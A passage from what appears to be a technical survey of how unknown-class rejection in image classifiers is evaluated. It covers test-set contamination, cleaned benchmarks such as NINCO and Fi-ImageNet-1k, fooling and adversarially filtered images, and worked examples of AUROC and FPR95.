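Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 images of unknown classes, and 100 of them contain a known object. With its threshold set to accept 95% of known images, a detector accepts 95 of these 100, as it should. It also accepts 180 of the 900 true unknowns, which is 20%. The evaluator counts 275 accepted images and reports an FPR95 of 27.5%, although the detector's real rate is 20%. In general,

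measured FPR95 = c × A + (1 − c) × F

where c is the contaminated share of the images, A is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, and F is the share of true unknowns that it accepts.

A weaker detector that often misses known objects in the background might accept only 60 of the 100 contaminated images, but 198 of the 900 true unknowns (22%). Its measured FPR95 would be 25.8%, which looks 1.7 points better than the first detector's, although its true FPR95 is two points worse.

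Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of this reversal, using a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50. One photograph shows a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. The transformer confidently labelled it "orange", which is a correct known label, but the test counted this as an error. The ResNet-50 wrongly labelled it "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that it rejected the picture, which the test counted as a success.

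Contaminated images can greatly inflate the measured error rate. On Places, a detector that rejected every true unknown but accepted 95% of the contaminated images would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. On Species, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images containing known objects.

They also measured how removing the contaminated images changed the comparison between two scores, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest known class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. With a vision transformer on Species, cleaning lowered the FPR95 of MSP by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis distance by 33.2. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore raised the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis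 distance by about seven points more than that of MSP on both sets.

More recently, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 21 scores using a large transformer, EVA02-L, on eleven of the audited sets, first in full and then on the cleaned samples from the audit. The lowest FPR95 of any score fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, averaged over the sets. On seven of the eleven sets, a different score came first after cleaning. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each and the leading scores are often close.

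Cleaning also changed which test sets looked difficult. The best FPR95 fell from 30.0% to 7.3% on the Easy part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but only from 33.1% to 24.0% on the Hard part, so the gap between them grew from about 3 points to almost 17. Vaze and colleagues had designed the two parts to differ in difficulty, but contamination, which is heavier in the Easy part, had hidden most of that difference in this network's scores.

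### NINCO, a set cleaned by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and challenging set requires looking at every picture. An automatic filter would need to recognise the same images that classifiers are tested on. The researchers built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes, and checked the images themselves instead of hiring labellers. They took 35 classes from Species and most of the others from datasets of food, scenes and household objects, or from websites such as Flickr.

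An ImageNet class often has several names, and they admitted a new class only if none of the known classes' names applied to it. One known class is labelled both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because it is still an orangutan, even though it is not Pongo pygmaeus. They allowed the northern elephant seal because it lacks the visible ears of a sea lion and so isn't one.

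They then inspected each photograph with a vision transformer's five most likely known classes displayed beside it, as a reminder of which known objects to look for. They removed the photograph if any part of a known object was visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also removed photographs that didn't show the unknown object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

NINCO has enough images per class to show where a detector fails. The best combination tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, often as bagels. A transformer trained on the larger ImageNet label list named the fur seals correctly 92% of the time, so the photographs contain enough detail to distinguish them from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the FPR95 for every class alongside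 the average, because a detector with a good average can still accept nearly every image of one class.

The strict rule also excludes from NINCO some pictures that deployed classifiers have to handle, such as a flying fox in front of oranges. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes for variety and difficulty rather than at random, so the average FPR95 depends on their choices as well as on the detector.

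### Clean images from a different source

For OpenImage-O, human labellers selected individual images without first choosing classes. They went through the test set of Open Images, a large collection of Flickr photographs, and picked out 17,632 that they judged to show nothing from ImageNet-1K. The images are varied, and the audit found fairly little contamination among them. But OpenImage-O did not follow ImageNet's collection procedure, so a detector might separate the two sets partly by how the pictures look rather than what they show. The same objection applies to NINCO.

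*ImageNet-OOD* aims to remove both problems at once. It takes its unknown classes from the full ImageNet database, so that known and unknown images share one collection procedure, and then tries to remove the contamination this source brings.

They first excluded every ImageNet-1K class and all classes above or below it in WordNet. This removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it is above ice cream, a known class. They also excluded every living thing, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. An animal labelled "herbivore" may well belong to a known cattle class, but WordNet does not connect the two classes. They then excluded classes that fall under the same broad heading as a known class, in case a network had learned the heading instead of the class.

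Finally, they spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. They dropped "viola" because it looks like "violin", and "aqualung" because nearly every picture shows a scuba diver wearing one. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. If one person had looked at every image in those six hours, they would have spent about 0.7 seconds on each, much less than they would need to search carefully for background objects.

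The table gives AUROCs from *ImageNet-OOD*, averaged over 13 networks. The known images in the last column are artistic renditions of ImageNet-1K classes, such as paintings and cartoons. ASH-B simplifies a network's features before computing the logits, and the nearest-neighbour score measures how close an image's features are to those of training images.

| Score | Ordinary known images against OpenImage-O | Ordinary known images against ImageNet-OOD | Artistic renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
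|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer scoring methods tested beats MSP by even one point. With artistic renditions as the known images, the newer methods do worse than MSP, and every method falls below 50%, which means it usually rates a painting of a known object as less likely to belong to a known class than a photograph of an unknown object.

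The two unknown sets differ in their classes as well as their sources, so the drop between the columns does not prove that the newer methods were detecting Flickr's style. Two other experiments test this more directly. In one, the researchers matched artistic renditions and ImageNet-OOD photographs by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured in the features of a separate network. ViM and two other newer scores still detected the renditions better than the photographs.

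The other experiment used networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a sound score should give an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. The scores did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to classify heavily blurred images of known classes as unknown, and noisy ones as known. Because the networks had no learned classes to use, these results reflected only the images' appearance.

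Excluding living things limits ImageNet-OOD, since ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred classes of dog alone. It can't be used to test whether a detector would reject a fur seal or a viceroy butterfly. NINCO is more useful for studying unknown classes like these, which are close to the known ones. Some classifiers were also trained earlier on ImageNet-OOD's images, as part of the full ImageNet database.

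### Photographing objects for the purpose

Researchers who take their own pictures can control what is in them. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents 3.1 million images in 444 classes, taken with a prototype industrial sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor feeds small objects such as nuts, grains, pasta and broken glass onto a chute, and a camera photographs each one as it falls in front of a plain blue background.

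Krumpl and colleagues took most of their precautions against contamination before the photography. They bought food-grade products or obtained seed from suppliers and plant breeders. They ran one class at a time through the machine and cleaned the machine after every run. Software then filtered out dust, dark images and objects that touched each other. Finally, they trained classifiers on part of the data and ran them on the rest, and people inspected the images that the classifiers flagged as suspicious.

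The dataset has four alternative sets of known classes: 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, or 324 undamaged foods. Near unknowns are other foods, and far unknowns are non-food objects. An "extreme" group contains photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, which look nothing like the dataset's own photographs of objects falling past a blue screen. A synthetic group contains images that imitate faults such as camera failures.

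The table gives the FPR95 of three scores, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs. GRAM compares patterns of activity inside the network with those that the training images produced.

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

MSP accepts more than half of the extreme images. GRAM is the best of the 22 methods tested. With a ResNet-18 and almonds as the known classes, it still accepts 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which are serious errors for a machine that sorts food.

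GRAM does well here but has done poorly elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, GRAM had an AUROC of 67.7% on the near group and MSP had 83.3%. On the near unknowns in ICONIC-444, GRAM averages 88.1% and MSP 79.9%. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to ICONIC-444's uniform images, which produce more regular features and so favour methods that examine features directly. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets would recommend the wrong method for the other setting.

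Krumpl and colleagues describe their dataset as "contamination-free", which is plausible because each picture shows a single object from one batch. The method only works for things that can be dropped down a chute, which excludes most of what people photograph, such as lakesides and fur seals.

### Unknown images inside ImageNet itself

Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, takes its unknown images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which evaluators normally use as a source of known images. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the set. Its annotators could not assign a known class to 2,597 of them, and marked 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

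Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators review every one of the 2,597. For each image, an annotator saw five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can read images, which either chose an ImageNet-1K class or gave its own specific label;
- reverse image search results, which might lead to the original web page or suggest a species;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the known classes that a vision-language model, which compares pictures with text, ranked closest to the image;
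- the known classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen when they corrected other images with the same original label.

One photograph labelled "electric ray" actually shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Before accepting the photograph as unknown, the annotators had to compare it with the classes from the last two kinds of evidence, in case it matched another known fish class.

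Two annotators independently judged each image. They labeled it known if it contained an object from any of the 1,000 classes, and unknown if it contained no such object and they could give the main object a specific name. Everything else was ambiguous, including corrupted images and objects they couldn't name. If the two annotators agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a third annotator reviewed the image with them, and they marked it ambiguous unless all three agreed.

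| ReImageNet's mark | Images | Unknown | Known | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The review confirmed only 205 (43%) of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside the label list, and found a known object in almost as many. Had an evaluator used all 474 images, the contamination rate would have been 49%, calculated as in the 2023 audit by leaving out unclear cases. ReImageNet's annotators were experts who had just worked through the whole validation set, so even an expert's judgement that no known class applies is weak evidence on its own.

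The 655 unknown images cover 522 concepts. The annotators marked 358 of them as close relatives of the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others are only loosely related to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

### Which systems produced the 51% and 64.4% figures

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two families of models on these images. The supervised classifiers were trained on ImageNet-1K labels, often after training on a larger collection. The vision-language models had no ImageNet-specific training and chose the class name whose text best matched the picture. The table uses the score that worked best for each model, and each range covers the models in that row.

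| Models and method | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K | 80.2% |
| Three classifiers first trained on the full ImageNet labels | 69.0–73.3% |
| Two classifiers first trained without labels, then on both ImageNet label lists | 65.0–67.8% |
| Two very large networks trained without labels, with one added layer trained on ImageNet-1K | 64.4–68.7% |
| Eight vision-language models, known class names only | 71.8–87.0% |
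| The same eight, with unknown names from WordNet | 68.9–80.2% |
| The same eight, with unknown names from GPT-5.4 | 51.3–73.4% |

The best supervised result, 64.4%, comes from DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, combined with a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance. This system still accepts almost two thirds of the unknown images.

The 51% figure comes from SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, used with a method called NegLabel. NegLabel gives the model a second list of names, for things outside the known classes. The score is the picture's total match with the known names divided by its total match with both lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a Denison barb has a total match of 6 with the known names and 2 with the extra names. The score is 6/8, or 0.75, and the system may accept the picture. Adding "Denison barb" to the second list, with a match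 of 12, lowers the score to 6/20, or 0.30, and the system can now reject the picture.

The original method takes its extra names from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known ones, so it tends to leave out close relatives. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused names for each known class. This lowered the average FPR95 of the eight models from 74.6% to 58.6%. SigLIP2-g had the lowest rate, 51.3%, which fell to 51.2% when the WordNet names were added. When the models were given the true names of all 522 concepts as a check, SigLIP2-g accepted only 6.0% of the images. No real system would have that list, but the result suggests that the models can distinguish the concepts and that the main problem is missing names.

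GPT-5.4 also supplied evidence to the annotators. If images it could identify were more likely to receive a confirmed name, the dataset may slightly favour a method that uses names from GPT-5.4. These names did better than the WordNet names on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but worse on average over 13 other test sets, with an FPR95 of 58.3% against 47.2%.

### How much weight Fi-ImageNet-1k can bear

EVA02-L, the most accurate supervised classifier, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from the same validation set as the known ones, so a difference in collection procedure is unlikely to make them easy to reject. Rozumnyi and colleagues accept that a shared origin does not remove every difference in appearance, but this is about as close a match as an evaluator can get with existing photographs.

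With only 655 images, each percentage has a standard error of up to about two points. That is far too small to explain the gap from NINCO, but it makes the order of the leading scores uncertain, since they are often less than three points apart. The more serious limit is that most concepts have only one image, so an evaluator can't calculate an FPR95 for each class, as NINCO allows, or tell whether a detector has trouble with tayras in general or just with one photograph of a tayra.

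How the images were selected matters more than how many there are. ImageNet's images came from web searches for each class name, and people confirmed that the pictures fitted. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of unknown objects that passed this check, so people had already mistaken every one of them for a known class. The set is useful for studying the hardest cases, but an FPR95 of 65% on it does not estimate how often a classifier accepts unknown images in general, which include much easier cases such as a selfie sent to a food classifier.

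ImageNet's training images came from the same procedure as its validation images, so they probably contain the same mistakes. The 655 confirmed unknowns are 1.3% of the validation set. At that rate, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images would show an unknown object under a known label. If some of these are diesel locomotives labelled "electric locomotive", a supervised classifier that accepts another diesel locomotive is doing what it was trained to do. Part of its 65% acceptance rate may therefore come from errors in the training data rather than a weakness in the confidence score. That explanation fits the vision-language models less well, since they had no ImageNet-specific training and still accepted most of the images when given only the known names.

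## Images selected or made to fool a classifier

The unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already misled people. Evaluators can also look for images that mislead a classifier, by generating synthetic pictures or filtering a large collection of photographs. Both approaches reveal errors that a random sample of images would rarely reveal. But both use a particular network to generate or select the images, so it is hard to tell what the results mean for other networks.

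### Searching for a fooling image

A fooling image is a synthetic picture that people can't recognise but that a network classifies with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images for LeNet, which classifies MNIST digits with a 0.94% error rate, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet-1K classifier with a 42.6% error rate.

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images by trial and error. It keeps an archive with one image for each known class, the one that has received the highest probability for that class so far. It then repeats four steps:

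1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the changed image.
4. If the changed image gets a higher probability for any class than the stored image for that class, put it in the archive instead.

The researchers tried two ways of representing an image. The first stores each pixel's values separately and starts from random noise, so most of the results look like television static. The second stores a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. If the formula includes a sine wave, for example, the pattern repeats across the image. Because one change to the formula can alter the whole image, the results tend to be regular patterns.

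A third technique, gradient ascent, starts from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. It uses the network's internal calculations to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class. It then changes the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats until the probability reaches 99.99%.

The table gives the results of the evolutionary searches.

| Network | Representation | Generations | Median confidence |
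|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even when the search varied each pixel separately, it found images that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with at least 99% confidence. AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%. An MSP threshold of 88% would therefore reject more than half of the real photographs and still accept about half of the formula images.

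Many of the formula images contain a few features that distinguish the class from others. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region a classifier labels "starfish" can extend far beyond the training photographs of starfish, so an image deep inside that region can get a high probability without resembling any of them. This explanation is similar to the idea of open space.

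Some of the evolved images, including a strawberry and a monarch butterfly, resemble their class once a viewer knows the label. An evaluator should have people check the images first, because a picture that passes for a drawing of a strawberry does not clearly belong to an unknown class.

### Whether fooling images work on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested formula images made for one network on a second network. The table shows how often both networks gave an image the same label.

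| Pair of networks | Same label |
|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks of the same design, with different random starting weights | 64.4% |
| Two digit networks of the same design, with different random starting weights | 46.0% |
| Images made for GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 20.7% |
| Images made for AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

With 1,000 classes, agreement of 17% to 21% is far above chance, so different networks must share some weaknesses. But high confidence transfers less well than the label. The two ImageNet networks of the same design both gave the same label with more than 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. These figures also don't reliably show whether a second network would reject an image, because it could give the image a different wrong label and still accept it.

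A fixed collection of fooling images is likely to be hardest for the network used to make it. Making new images for every network avoids this problem, but the result depends on how long the search runs and which confidence score it targets.

Averaging the outputs of several networks doesn't prevent them from being fooled. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, they had images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

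Training on fooling images gave mixed results. The researchers added 9,000 of them to AlexNet's training set as an extra class and ran a new search against the retrained network. The median confidence dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. With LeNet, they repeated the cycle through 15 networks, and the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15% on the last one.

The retrained AlexNet may have learned to detect a style of picture. When shown 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula, it labelled 45 of them as fooling images. An evaluator who uses fooling images as a negative class should therefore test the system on images made by a different technique.

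### Noise, blobs and scrambled photographs

Evaluators also use synthetic images that they haven't optimised against any network. These include random noise, in which every pixel has a random value; blobs, which are smooth random shapes; and scrambled photographs, which are cut into tiles and shuffled. Evaluators can test every classifier on the same images, and they don't use any of the classifiers to choose them.

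Testing a detector on random noise images measures how it handles typical meaningless images, while a search looks for the ones it handles worst. Suppose a detector accepts one noise image in 10,000. A test with 1,000 noise images would probably show no errors, but a blind search through 100,000 would find about ten accepted images. An evolutionary search should find more, because it builds on its best attempts.

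Rejecting noise is weak evidence that a system can reject new classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that some commonly used unnatural images can be detected from local image statistics alone. A detector could reject static because neighbouring pixels don't match, yet still accept a photograph of a fox as a dog. Noise can also be hard to reject, as Vaze and colleagues found with their CIFAR-100 classifier.

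Whether a classifier should reject a scrambled photograph depends on the size of the tiles. A photograph of a dog cut into four large tiles is still recognisable, so it belongs to a known class and only its appearance has changed. With hundreds of tiny tiles, nobody could name the animal, though much of the fur's colour and texture remains. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that ignored the order of image regions still performed competitively on ImageNet. Such a classifier would have little basis for rejecting a scrambled dog.

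### Filtering real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for unmodified photographs that fool classifiers. Their method, adversarial filtering, starts with a large pool of images and keeps only those on which a chosen model fails. They used it to build two test sets that require opposite responses from a classifier.

| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7,500 | 2,000 |
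| Contents | Known classes | Unknown classes |
| Error that the filter looked for | Wrong label | High confidence in a known class |
| Correct response | Accept and name the object | Reject |
| Original measure | Accuracy | AUPR |

A system that rejects an ImageNet-A photograph of a dragonfly makes a mistake under the class rule, since dragonfly is a known class. This matters when an evaluator combines the two sets in one test.

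For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet-1K classes that are different enough that confusing any two would be a serious error, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The table uses the dragonfly class as an example.

| Step | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
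| Remove those that the filter networks handled well enough | 8,925 |
| Keep at most 15 photographs for each type of confusion | 1,452 |
| Select clear photographs by hand | 80 |

The filter used two ResNet-50 networks and ten crops of each photograph. It removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. A limit of 15 photographs per wrong predicted label then prevented a few common confusions from dominating the set, so the 1,452 photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong labels.

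Only about one in a thousand downloaded images ended up in ImageNet-A. The researchers could have chosen hundreds more from the last shortlist if they'd had more time, but the filter had already removed 89% of the downloads. So a 2% score on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a network misnames 98% of dragonflies in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from the full ImageNet database, excluding the ImageNet-1K classes. They kept photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. One example is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which resembles the triceratops, a known class.

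### The original results and later ones

The table gives some of the original results. On ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, accuracy is usually at least 90%. The AUPR uses MSP as the confidence score, and random scores would give about 16.7% on ImageNet-O.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 16.2% |
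| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

None of these networks was used to filter the images, so the errors carry over to other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people name about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. They attribute many of the networks' errors to reliance on colour, texture and background. For example, the networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

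Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested the role of the background. Objects in ImageNet-A often take up little of the picture and appear in cluttered or unusual places. The researchers used an object detector to propose regions that might contain an object, then took the most confident classification of any region as the answer. This raised one EfficientNet-B7 network's accuracy from 44.7% to 53.95%, the best result at the time for a model trained only on ImageNet-1K. That five-year-old figure doesn't indicate what current classifiers can do.

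ImageNet-O is now much easier for at least one strong classifier. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L reached an FPR95 of 18.0% with the best of 21 scoring methods, compared with 95% for random scoring. But EVA02-L had been trained on ImageNet-21k, the full database from which the ImageNet-O photographs come. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against testing such models on ImageNet-O because training on the database makes the task trivial.

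Contamination also makes EVA02-L's 18.0% error rate hard to interpret. The 2023 audit found known objects in 20.2% of its ImageNet-O sample. If the same share of the whole set is contaminated, the model's error rate on true unknowns could be anywhere from 0% to 22.6%. It would be 0% if the model accepted 89% of the contaminated images, since these would account for the entire 18.0%, and 22.6% if it accepted none of them.

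### Whether a filtered set is unfair to the filter network

Selecting unknown images because they fooled one classifier can make that classifier look worse than an equally good one. Suppose classifiers A and B each accept 20% of a large pool of unknown images, and 8% of the pool fools both. If an evaluator keeps only the images that fooled A, then A accepts every image in the resulting set and B accepts 40% of them (8/20). Keeping only the images that fooled B would reverse the result.

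This seems to have happened to ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues tested 525 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet-O, and ResNet-50 did worst. They conclude that the set is strongly biased against ResNet-50 and against softmax confidence, the score used in the filter.

The bias against relatives of ResNet-50 is harder to establish. The ResNet-50 in the table above has the same design as the filter network, but Hendrycks and colleagues trained it separately. It scored about the same as DenseNet-121 on both sets, so most of the disadvantage may be specific to the filter network's trained weights. On ImageNet-A, Li and colleagues list the standard ResNet-50 at 0.00%, as expected if that network filtered the photographs.

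Other ResNets also did worse than the newer designs, but that may be because they are weaker classifiers. A more direct test would be to filter the same pool with a different network and check whether the ranking changes. Until someone has done this for a given set, it is safest to leave the filter network out of the ranking and to treat small differences between networks similar to it and other designs with caution.

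### Grading unknown classes by difficulty for each model

Galil and colleagues propose building a separate test for each classifier. They start with the full ImageNet database and remove the ImageNet-1K classes and the classes above and below them in WordNet. They also remove duplicates and classes that are part of a known object or contain one. For example, they remove "pool table" because "pool ball" is a known class. Users can choose whether to keep pairs that look alike but have different uses, such as a cue ball and a ping-pong ball.

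Each remaining class has 200 photographs, 150 for measuring its difficulty and 50 for the test. The difficulty of a class is the classifier's average confidence on the 150 photographs. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes. They select 11 of these groups as difficulty levels, from level 0 (the easiest) through level 5 (the median) to level 10 (the hardest).

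For example, six unknown classes might have average confidences of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. With groups of two, level 0 would contain the first two classes, level 5 the third and fourth, and level 10 the last two.

Measuring a class's difficulty on one set of photographs and testing on another improves on the ImageNet-O filter. A class enters level 10 because the classifier tends to be confident about it, but the individual test photographs are not selected for being misclassified.

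Most unknown classes appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one of the 525 classifiers, so a class's difficulty depends heavily on the model. There are exceptions, such as the viceroy butterfly, which was among the hardest classes for most or all of the classifiers.

The best classifiers were mostly the same at neighbouring levels. The correlation between the rankings was 0.99 for levels 5 and 6, but 0.38 for levels 0 and 10. The best version of CLIP, a vision-language model, beat 96% of the other classifiers on average over all levels but fell below the median at level 10. The best confidence score can also depend on the level. For one vision transformer, replacing MSP with another score, ODIN, improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. ODIN made some other classifiers worse.

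Individual tests make classifiers harder to compare, because two classifiers at the same level are usually tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that they can still be compared at level 10. Suppose classifier A has an AUROC of 60% on its own hardest classes and classifier B has 55% on its own. A should do no worse on B's hardest classes than on its own, so it should score at least 60% there, which is higher than B's 55%.

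This argument is only approximate, because the classes with the highest average confidence may not be exactly those with the lowest AUROC. It also establishes A's advantage only on B's hardest classes. B could still score above 60% on A's hardest classes.

Contamination could be a more serious problem. The 2023 audit found known objects in 38.2% of its sample from this benchmark. Classifiers tend to be confident about photographs that contain known objects, so contaminated classes are probably concentrated in the hardest levels, where a high confidence score may be correct.

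### Near unknowns that receive high confidence

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, May 2026) selects the hardest images when scoring. It takes unknown images from the bird, aircraft and Hard ImageNet parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, selects those to which the classifier gave a top probability of at least 0.9, and measures the share of these that each rejection method accepted. On the birds, MSP accepted 16.3% of all unknown images but 44.2% of the high-confidence ones.

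The measure is relevant to systems in which people review only the uncertain cases, because nobody would check these errors. But it is biased against MSP for the same reason as ImageNet-O. MSP is the top probability, so any MSP threshold below 0.9 accepts every selected image, while other scores can reject some of them.

Chen and colleagues also claim that stronger encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features, can make the problem worse. They compared ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a newer encoder trained without labels, on the aircraft photographs. The first two rows of the table use the default MSP thresholds, which reject different shares of known images. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the paper, where DINOv2 has a stricter threshold that rejects 69.8% of known images.

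| Encoder and threshold | Known images accepted and named correctly | High-confidence unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, default | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2, default | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2, stricter | 29.5% | 32.6% |

With the stricter threshold, DINOv2 accepts a smaller share of its high-confidence unknowns than ResNet-50 does and still correctly classifies almost three times as many known images, although the first two rows seem to show that the stronger encoder is more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because each encoder has its own set of high-confidence images. The results support the conclusion that a stronger encoder doesn't remove the problem, but they can't show that stronger encoders increase the risk, because they cover only one dataset and the thresholds aren't matched.

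The paper's method, EGUR-A, checks whether an image is close enough to the training images of its predicted class, and whether its features fit the overall pattern of known images. The table compares it with MSP and ViM using the DINOv2 encoder. Within each row, all three methods reject the same share of known images. The first figure in each pair is the share of all unknown images accepted, and the second is the share of high-confidence unknown images accepted.

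| Dataset | Known images rejected | MSP, all / high-confidence | ViM, all / high-confidence | EGUR-A, all / high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 9.7% / 26.1% | 12.9% / 24.6% | 11.6% / 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 11.6% / 32.6% | 7.8% / 9.7% | 8.8% / 7.1% |
| ImageNet, Hard | 23.8% | 24.1% / 84.7% | 11.6% / 36.0% | 12.7% / 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepts the fewest high-confidence unknowns on all three datasets, but MSP accepts the fewest unknowns overall on birds, and ViM does on the other two. These thresholds reject far more known images than the 5% that FPR95 allows, so the results don't show which method would be best at a more practical setting. Evaluators who report results on high-confidence unknowns should also report the acceptance rate for all unknown images and the share of known images that the system rejects.

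## Measuring rejection on its own

The evaluator runs the classifier on every test image and records a confidence score for each. AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR summarise how well these scores separate known images from unknown ones. They depend only on the order of the scores and on which images are known, so ten images are enough to show how they work.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Suppose five known images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five unknown images score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. Each row of the table shows what a system accepts with that row's score as its threshold.

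| Threshold | Image with this score | Known images accepted | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Known | 1 | 0 |
| 0.97 | Unknown | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | Known | 2 | 1 |
| 0.90 | Known | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | Known | 4 | 1 |
| 0.70 | Unknown | 4 | 2 |
| 0.60 | Known | 5 | 2 |
| 0.50 | Unknown | 5 | 3 |
| 0.40 | Unknown | 5 | 4 |
| 0.20 | Unknown | 5 | 5 |

AUROC compares every known image with every unknown one:

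AUROC = (pairs in which the known image scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each known image with each unknown image gives 25 pairs. The known image at 0.99 scores higher than all five unknown images, those at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The known image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 80%.

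The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold falls. Each of the five unknown images moves the curve right by one fifth of the plot's width, at heights of 1/5, 4/5, 1, 1 and 1. The area is the average of these heights, 80%, which equals the share of pairs won.

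FPR95 looks at a single threshold:

FPR95 = unknown images scoring t or more / all unknown images

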